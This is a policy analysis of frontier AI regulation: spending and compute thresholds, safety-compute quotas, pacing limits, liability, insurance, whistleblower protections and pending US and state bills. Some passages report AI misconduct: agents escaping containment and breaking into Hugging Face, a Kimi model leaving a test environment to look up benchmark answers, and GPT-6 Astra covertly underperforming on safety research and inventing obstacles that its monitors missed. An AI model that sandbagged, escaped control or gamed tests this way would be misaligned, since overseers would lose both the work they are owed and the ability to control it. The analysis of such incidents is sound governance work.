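Ball's draft has a similar gap. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model that deceives to get around its developer's controls, but only "outside an evaluation context", and these agents were being evaluated. Another item covers loss of control that causes property loss, so the incident might qualify if Hugging Face's clean-up costs count as property loss. METR's recommendation doesn't depend on such definitions. METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst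 cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A spending threshold would leave out some organisations that need these rules. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before an event in August. The institute is a government body that tests powerful models with their safeguards switched off, so its containment matters as much as a company's, but it doesn't spend $1 billion a year developing models. A rule for anyone who tests such models would cover it.

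### Which other powers could have reached the prototype?

Several of the licensing proposals would apply before release, and some could have covered the OpenAI prototype. The table shows what each would have needed to prevent the break-in.

| Power | Could it apply to an unreleased model? | What it would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Release licence (MONITOR Act) | No | The prototype was never going to be released |
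| Development licence (Anderljung and colleagues) | Yes | A condition on containment, and a regulator who knew about the May incidents |
| Testing before internal deployment (SAFE AI Act draft) | Yes | Evaluators inside OpenAI who recognised the warning signs, since the break-in happened during a test |
| Emergency suspension (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | Officials who learned of the danger in time and judged it catastrophic and imminent |

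The development licence looks the most promising, because the regulator could attach conditions before training began and withdraw the licence if the company broke them. The 2023 proposal for such a licence included a register of safety incidents, so the May message board should have been on record well before the attack. But the conditions would all be rules about how the company works, so in practice the licence is a way to enforce entity-based duties.

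An emergency suspension would probably have come too late. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the break-in until 20 July, and the company itself soon quarantined the prototype. If OpenAI had been required to report the June alert, the Commerce Secretary could have acted sooner, but strange messages on an internal server would have been weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

Even the export-control letter that shut down Fable 5 could in principle have applied to an internal model, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. But barring OpenAI's foreign staff from using the prototype would not have stopped its agents.

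### Splitting companies and following weak rules

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting up. For example, one that spends $1.5 billion a year could divide its research among three subsidiaries with $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion. American labour law can treat several related firms as one employer, and banking law uses a test of common control. Since so few companies are near the frontier, one that suddenly split up would also attract attention.

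Ball's draft statute adds together the spending of all affiliates, including any company that owns at least 25% of another's voting interests, so the three subsidiaries would count as one developer that spends $1.5 billion. The rule works less well for unaffiliated partners. If two independent laboratories each spent $700 million a year and shared their discoveries, neither would cross a threshold of $1 billion a year.

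A harder objection is that a company can follow good procedures and still produce a dangerous model. It might have an excellent risk committee, careful hiring and secure offices, but release a model that helps people make biological weapons because its tests missed the danger. A careless company could also build a harmless model by luck.

Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that an entity-based law may include duties about particular models. It could require the company to test each system it deploys, or to bring in independent auditors before a risky decision. Unlike a model-based law, it would cover the company before anyone knows how dangerous its models are. On this view, the objection is a reason to choose strong duties rather than a model-based trigger.

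The answer is less convincing for the version SmarterX describes, in which auditors check whether a lab has followed its own framework. A lab that sets low standards and meets them would pass. Someone outside the lab needs to set at least a minimum standard, including how much danger is too much. An entity-based law then needs the same tests of dangerous capabilities as a licensing law, with all their current faults.

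One proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would give this job to a self-regulatory body that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body, and the proposal relies on the supervisor and careful governance design to prevent that. The body would at least stop each company from writing its own standard, although the companies might still agree on a low one.

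### Small and foreign developers

The most serious objection to the $1 billion threshold is that dangerous models may come from developers it doesn't cover. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

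| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | 85.7% |

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the model kept general coding skills, which probably explain much of its remaining hacking ability. The cuts took 9.5 percentage points off an improvement of about 57 over the previous model, so the released model kept roughly five-sixths of the gain.

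The precaution still had some effect. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open release. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, but the released version scored below it. But a standard set relative to other models loosens whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous one.

Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro's predecessor also escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. If OpenAI's prototype does something similar, OpenAI can isolate it or shut it down. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, each of them has to contain their own copy, and rules about the developer's laboratory no longer help.

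The main obstacle to regulating Moonshot is that it is in China. Its spending is less of an obstacle, since it built a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters and may well spend a great deal. British and American government testers evaluated K3 before its weights came out (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), but neither government could make a Beijing company wait for the result. An American licensing law would have the same problem, so foreign developers are not a reason to prefer licensing to entity-based regulation.

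China could regulate Moonshot itself. Baptista reports that in October its government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The rules were still a draft, and it isn't clear how they would apply to a general-purpose model that is good at both.

American rules for developers could still slow foreign competitors indirectly. Truth on the Market notes that Washington was trying to stop fraudulent access to American companies' models and chip smuggling, not open weights themselves. Requiring developers to detect fraudulent customers and protect research secrets would make American technology harder to copy, but it wouldn't affect what foreign laboratories discover themselves.

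Small domestic developers are a bigger problem for the entity-based approach, because a government has authority over them but the spending threshold leaves them out. For example, at one dollar per 10^18 operations, training a specialised biology model with 10^23 operations, the threshold for such models in President Biden's 2023 order, costs $100,000. That is a ten-thousandth of the $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan use.

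Such models already exist outside the large AI companies. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA with 40 billion parameters. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which works out at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations and a little over $2 million at the same price. As a voluntary precaution, the developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, but anyone who downloads the model can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

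A rule aimed at models with certain biological abilities could cover a project like this, however small its budget. So could a lower compute threshold for biology, like the one in Biden's order. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for adding either to an entity-based law, but they reject organising all frontier regulation around such rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier in general. If only a manageable number of smaller firms were building models with a particular danger, a second entity-based law could cover those firms. They doubt that this approach would work for long once dangerous capabilities had spread widely. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

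They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. Defenders would probably need the most capable models available, so the companies that build them would still need regulating.

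## Can the law direct a lab's compute, incentives and access?

Rules about how a developer reports incidents or guards its secrets leave it free to decide how fast to build more capable models and how much to spend on making them safe. A legislature could influence those decisions more directly by controlling how the developer uses its computers, changing what the company and its staff stand to lose if something goes wrong, or restricting who can get advanced chips and models.

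### A fixed share for safety research

The simplest rule about compute would reserve a share of it, or of the lab's research budget, for safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute the company had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20%.

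Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have become less significant over time, because it covered a fifth of the compute the company had in mid-2023. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is 2.5% of its 2026 total. A law could avoid this by requiring a set share of current compute and having an auditor check it.

Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, began largely as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A company under a quota would have a strong incentive to count work like that as safety research.

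A quota also has to take compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers and concentrating the safety work early cuts that to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

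Gan's percentages rest on the assumption that more safety compute produces more useful safety knowledge. OpenAI reported a reason to doubt this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its researchers gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. If the same gap held for all of a lab's safety work, the lab would need about 1.6 times as much compute to get the same amount done.

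The gap may not be that general. OpenAI associated it with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and a model could reasonably have refused some of the tasks openly, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. But a quota would count the compute whether or not a model showed the gap. A law could instead require a result, such as a monitoring system that catches a certain share of misbehaviour planted by auditors. That would be harder to satisfy with useless work, although somebody would have to keep the test up to date.

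### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

A safety quota doesn't stop a company from getting more chips and speeding up all its work at once. In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers pacing more sensible than stopping development and restarting it later in a worse position, but complains that nobody knows what it would involve.

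The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government some control over how labs develop AI. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI systems that improve their successors. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to set and stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

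A limit on inputs is easier to obey than a limit on capabilities, because a company can cap its compute in advance but may not know how capable a model is until it has trained it. Under the quoted wording, the companies specify the limits, so how strict those limits are would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject one that was too loose.

Human oversight of AI research could weaken during the bill's 18-month delay. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude made consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research, under human supervision. An oversight rule could cap this share. But Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and a company near the cap would be tempted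 to choose a lenient rater. An outside check is possible in principle. AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the evidence left METR very uncertain.

### Auditing where the compute goes

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has the most detailed plan for limiting inputs. Each company would log who ran each job on its chips, on which hardware, for how long, and with which model and data. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which independent auditors would check. The table gives the plan's hypothetical example of a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

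| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean deal with the labelling problem by counting any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes relabelling harder but could also discourage useful safety work that has some commercial value. They admit there are many edge cases.

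They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year probably won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A percentage cap also allows more compute for capabilities research as a company grows. If a company's total compute doubles every year, 15% of it will, in a little over two years, equal 66% of what the company has now. Serving more customers might speed up this growth by bringing in money for chips. A legislature that wanted a lasting limit would have to cap the amount of research compute as well as its share.

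The audits would also have to be very good. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on inputs needs audits, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. In the longer version of their plan, Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reports using 15% on capabilities research might be using 21%.

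Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible way to control the pace of AI development.

### When better algorithms drive progress

Better algorithms weaken a cap on the size of training runs, just as they weaken a compute threshold. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on all research compute, like Larsen and Dean's, should therefore slow algorithmic progress too, though probably by a smaller proportion than it cuts compute, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

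Kaplan's post replied to Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss. Such a limit would account for better algorithms but not for what a model learns after pretraining. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A company could manipulate the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite. The model would get the worst possible perplexity score but could still do almost anything. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or have trouble deciding whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

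A company that has reached a loss limit can keep improving its algorithms and save the results for later. If the government lifts the limit, or the company decides to break it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Someone could also steal the unused methods. A cap on research compute has a similar problem, because a company could switch its chips back to capabilities research overnight. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules, because the delay has value even if capabilities partly catch up afterwards.

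Any of these limits would have to cover a company's unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three such models, and the one from November was clearly more capable than Anthropic's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### Who pays for the damage

Liability law leaves developers to choose their own precautions but makes them pay when the precautions fail. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be the kind of case it is meant to cover. Normally, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. If the draft's rule applies without proof of carelessness, as Hashim and colleagues' description suggests, Hugging Face would only have to prove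 what the agents did and what the damage cost. A House Democrat floated a separate draft in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would have reason to spend up to $1 billion on preventing the disaster, when $10 billion would be justified. So although liability works well for break-ins and fraud, it works badly for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are mostly about.

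Dean Ball would instead reward developers for good practices by protecting them from some lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. The bodies would audit each developer every year, and a certified developer could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

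Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is weaker for a model that teaches a customer how to make a pathogen, since a telephone doesn't supply the expertise. Ball partly allows for this by suggesting that the protection from liability could weaken or disappear above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

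Although Ball's plan looks like the opposite of the SAFE AI Act's rule, the two mostly deal with different harms.

| What happens | SAFE AI Act draft | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a model to defraud people | Not an unintended action by the model, so probably outside the rule | A certified developer is protected |
| A model escapes from a company's test and attacks another company | The developer is liable | The developer can still be sued, certified or not |
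| A customer's AI agent does damage that nobody intended | The developer is liable | Depends on whether it counts as misuse by the customer |

A legislature could adopt both. Stricter liability for misuse would even make Ball's plan more attractive to developers, because a company that expects to win lawsuits gains little from protection against them.

The private certifiers might still compete for customers by being lenient. Ball's main safeguard is that the government could withdraw a certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. That is a strong threat against a small certifier, but officials might hesitate to use it against one that covered half the industry.

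### Insurance

Insurers have a financial interest in preventing accidents, so a law requiring developers to carry insurance would give someone outside the company a reason to inspect it. The United States has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957. They must buy private coverage, currently $500 million per site, and all of them contribute to a shared pool if the damage from an accident exceeds that amount. Together these provide about $16 billion.

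The shared pool would suit AI in one respect, because each developer would have a reason to complain about a careless competitor. But insurers need to estimate how likely an accident is, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If no insurer will sell the required cover, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. A legislature could avoid that by requiring less cover, but then insurers would have little reason to worry about the largest risks.

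### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a safety problem before any regulator, insurer or court does. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report certain dangers or violations. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people at the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

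A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of whether that list is long enough. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

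Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may reasonably limit what its staff share, even with an invited evaluator, because AI secrets are valuable and a leak can be a safety problem. But SB 53's list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one about a danger can't rely on that part of the law. A legislature that requires outside audits could fix this by protecting honest answers to an auditor's questions and letting the company redact secrets from the published report.

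### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, developers promised the Trump administration that they would hire such auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

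The commitments concern the developer's organisation, and no training compute threshold or test score triggers them. They are also much quicker than a statute, giving the companies three months to act, compared with 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act. But the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they find out the minimum standards, and the Accord doesn't legally require them to follow the auditors' advice. Its force depends on how much the companies want to stay on good terms with the administration, which may be quite a lot after the export-control letter in June.

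### Chips and cloud computing

A government can also influence developers, including some it can't regulate directly, through their suppliers. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, and argues that the US could therefore slow its own developers without losing its lead. The argument depends on the export controls working.

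Smuggling is the main weakness of export controls on chips. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing of any diversion. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to be able to confirm their location. Ball objects to controls built into chips because they would add a security vulnerability to all frontier AI hardware and encourage other countries to develop their own. The security objection is stronger against a remote off-switch than against a chip that only reports its location.

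A developer that can't buy chips can rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when the Biden administration left office. Banks do similar checks on people who open accounts, and cloud companies already know how much computing each customer buys.

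These checks work best for very large training runs, because few customers need that much compute. A customer could still use shell companies or split the work among several providers, although splitting makes training slower and harder to manage. Smaller runs are much harder to spot. At the chip speeds in the earlier example, 1,000 chips can perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days, which is enough to train a powerful specialised model, and many ordinary businesses rent clusters of that size. The largest American developers also use their own data centres, where checks on cloud customers would not apply.

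### Access to finished models

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registration scheme that buyers would help enforce. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government before offering them in the country, and disclose in confidence how they trained and tested them. The models wouldn't have to pass any test to be registered. Businesses that buy a model, or services based on it, would face penalties if they didn't check its registration, as employers do if they fail to check a worker's right to work. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and businesses would have to stop using the model.

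This would give the United States some power over a foreign developer such as Moonshot, which would have to register if it wanted American business customers. It would do less about criminals, who would use a model without checking whether its developer was registered. Hadfield also leaves open whether the requirement should cover a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it internally. The developer couldn't block that use, because the model wouldn't be running on its servers.

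Governments can also have a dangerous model released in stages, so that the people defending against its capabilities get it first. Anthropic released Mythos this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. A statute could make the practice a rule, with published criteria for trusted users, a requirement that those users protect their access, and a date by which officials must widen access or explain why not. Without that deadline, a hospital or a small software project might wait months for access while its larger suppliers fixed their own flaws.

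As with licensing, the delay from staged access helps most with software flaws, which defenders can fix before a similar open-weight model appears. Staged access does nothing about a model that has no outside users yet, such as OpenAI's prototype.

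## Which approach do current laws and bills take, and whom do they miss?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act mostly require developers to plan for severe risks, publish part of the plan and report what goes wrong. None of the frontier AI laws that legislatures had passed by late 2026 sets a developer's safety budget or specifies which customers get a new model first.

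| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations; stricter duties if the developer also has over $500 million in yearly revenue | All developers: a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, no retaliation against certain whistleblowers. Large ones: a published safety framework and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
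| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same two tests | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of large developers with a new state office | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A model above 10^26 operations, with company size as a second test | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports | 1 January 2027, the state's default for laws passed by the end of May |
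| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, or one that the Commission designates | Testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model and its hardware | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws and defends their reliance on disclosure. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

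SB 53 mixes the two approaches in both whom it covers and what it requires. A company of any size becomes a frontier developer by training one model with more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also report the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and have a safety framework. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales surge in January can avoid these extra requirements for the rest of that year.

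Even a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. This matters a lot if Kaplan is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. One model above that level would bring Anthropic under SB 53, but the law would still not require reports on the smaller ones. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less careful developer wouldn't have to. The hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe would close this gap.

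The EU's rules are the most model-based of the four. They have no revenue or spending test, so a small company with one model above 10^25 operations has the same core duties as Google. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt it from these duties, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

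In practice, though, much of what the EU asks for concerns the company. Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice, published in July 2025, which they can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to keep a safety framework, decide who in the company is responsible for which risks, and protect their models from theft. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and must find its own way to show that it does.

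### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act has a similar structure, with more tiers and heavier duties at the top. The lowest tier has no company test, so it covers every frontier developer. Each must publish a report with every new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

Some of these incidents are reportable even if they hurt no one. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives includes theft of a model's weights and "loss of control" of a model, but doesn't define "loss of control". The escape onto the internet that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 would arguably have been reportable if the model involved had used more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI could have replied that it lost control of a test, not the model, so the sponsors should define the phrase.

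The next tier, for "large" developers, covers those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Developers have to check both figures on the first day of every month. The revenue test is far easier to meet than California's, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year.

The spending test counts all spending on developing AI, not just frontier research, so a developer gains nothing by reclassifying its engineers.

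The government would set minimum requirements for a large developer's safety framework. The developer would have to register, pay for its yearly audit, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models about every three months. A privately held developer would also have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it when it registers.

"Very large" developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. In addition to the other requirements, they must retain an independent verification organisation, which reports on them at least every six months. This organisation judges whether the company's framework and practices are good enough, whereas the auditor in the tier below checks whether the company followed its framework.

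"Good enough" means that the developer has reduced risk to the point where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, but few people would want a verifier to approve a 1% chance of a disaster that size. The definition also makes it easier for a model to pass if its developer is optimistic about its benefits, as developers tend to be.

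If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, existing large developers would need frameworks by 1 January 2028. The verification duty for very large developers would begin a year after Commerce first licensed a verification organisation able to take on a client. Since officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, that duty would probably not begin before the middle of 2028.

The bill's most puzzling provision would let an official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years and set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official could not do. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that strongly supports the bill, wants Congress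 to allow changes in both directions.

### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act is a cut-down revision of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the draft also covered subjects such as AI literacy and international standards.

The sponsors closed one gap in coverage in the revision. The June thresholds were based only on revenue, so a laboratory with rich investors but no product could have trained frontier models without any duties. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added the power to suspend a model in an emergency.

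They also dropped some useful provisions. King notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, through the 2029 fiscal year. The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Members of the public, presumably including employees, can send Commerce incident reports in confidence, but the reporting rules don't stop a company from firing an employee it identifies as the source.

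The biggest change was to preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't displace a state law by itself.

The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave as examples California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and the part of SB 942 on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. DLA Piper thought the wording could also displace the three state frontier laws. More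 than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision.

The July bill would preempt only state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI that cover transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws such as those against fraud. AB 2013 and SB 942 would therefore probably survive.

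The change left the state frontier laws worse off. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. It describes the clause as a ban on "new substantive obligations", and King likewise writes that the clause takes precedence over new state laws. This leaves some doubt about whether it reaches SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A court would have to decide whether existing duties count as new. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive in any case, since they aren't on the list of three subjects.

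Critics of the June draft liked the July revision better. King quotes Charlie Bullock, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the revision "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

King favors preemption, arguing that state laws can duplicate or contradict each other and that a contradiction could force a company to make separate products for separate states. The argument is good for AI law in general but weak for these three laws. New York copied most of California's language, and a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The burden would grow if other states passed laws that differed more.

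Compliance with a federal law could also count as compliance with state laws, without Congress overriding them. SB 53 lets California's emergency services agency accept compliance with a suitable federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own. If other states did the same, developers would report each incident once, and the state rules would remain in force if Congress repealed the federal rule or a court struck it down.

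No federal frontier AI bill had become law by early December, so no federal law yet competes with the state laws. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees when it was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan listed no further action in early September (*US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up that month and add language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

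### Four invented developers

The gaps in these triggers are easier to see with examples. Consider four developers:

- A giant earns $80 billion a year and spends $20 billion a year on AI. It has trained many models, each with 6 × 10^25 operations.
- A start-up has no revenue. It has spent $2 billion over three years, $1.2 billion of it in the last year, and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
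- A foreign lab spends $200 million a year, has almost no revenue, and publishes the weights of a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.
- A small biology company has trained a model of DNA with 10^24 operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that cost $1 million.

The table shows what happens to each under SB 53, the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, the FRONTIER Act, and a trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

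| | SB 53 | EU rules | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
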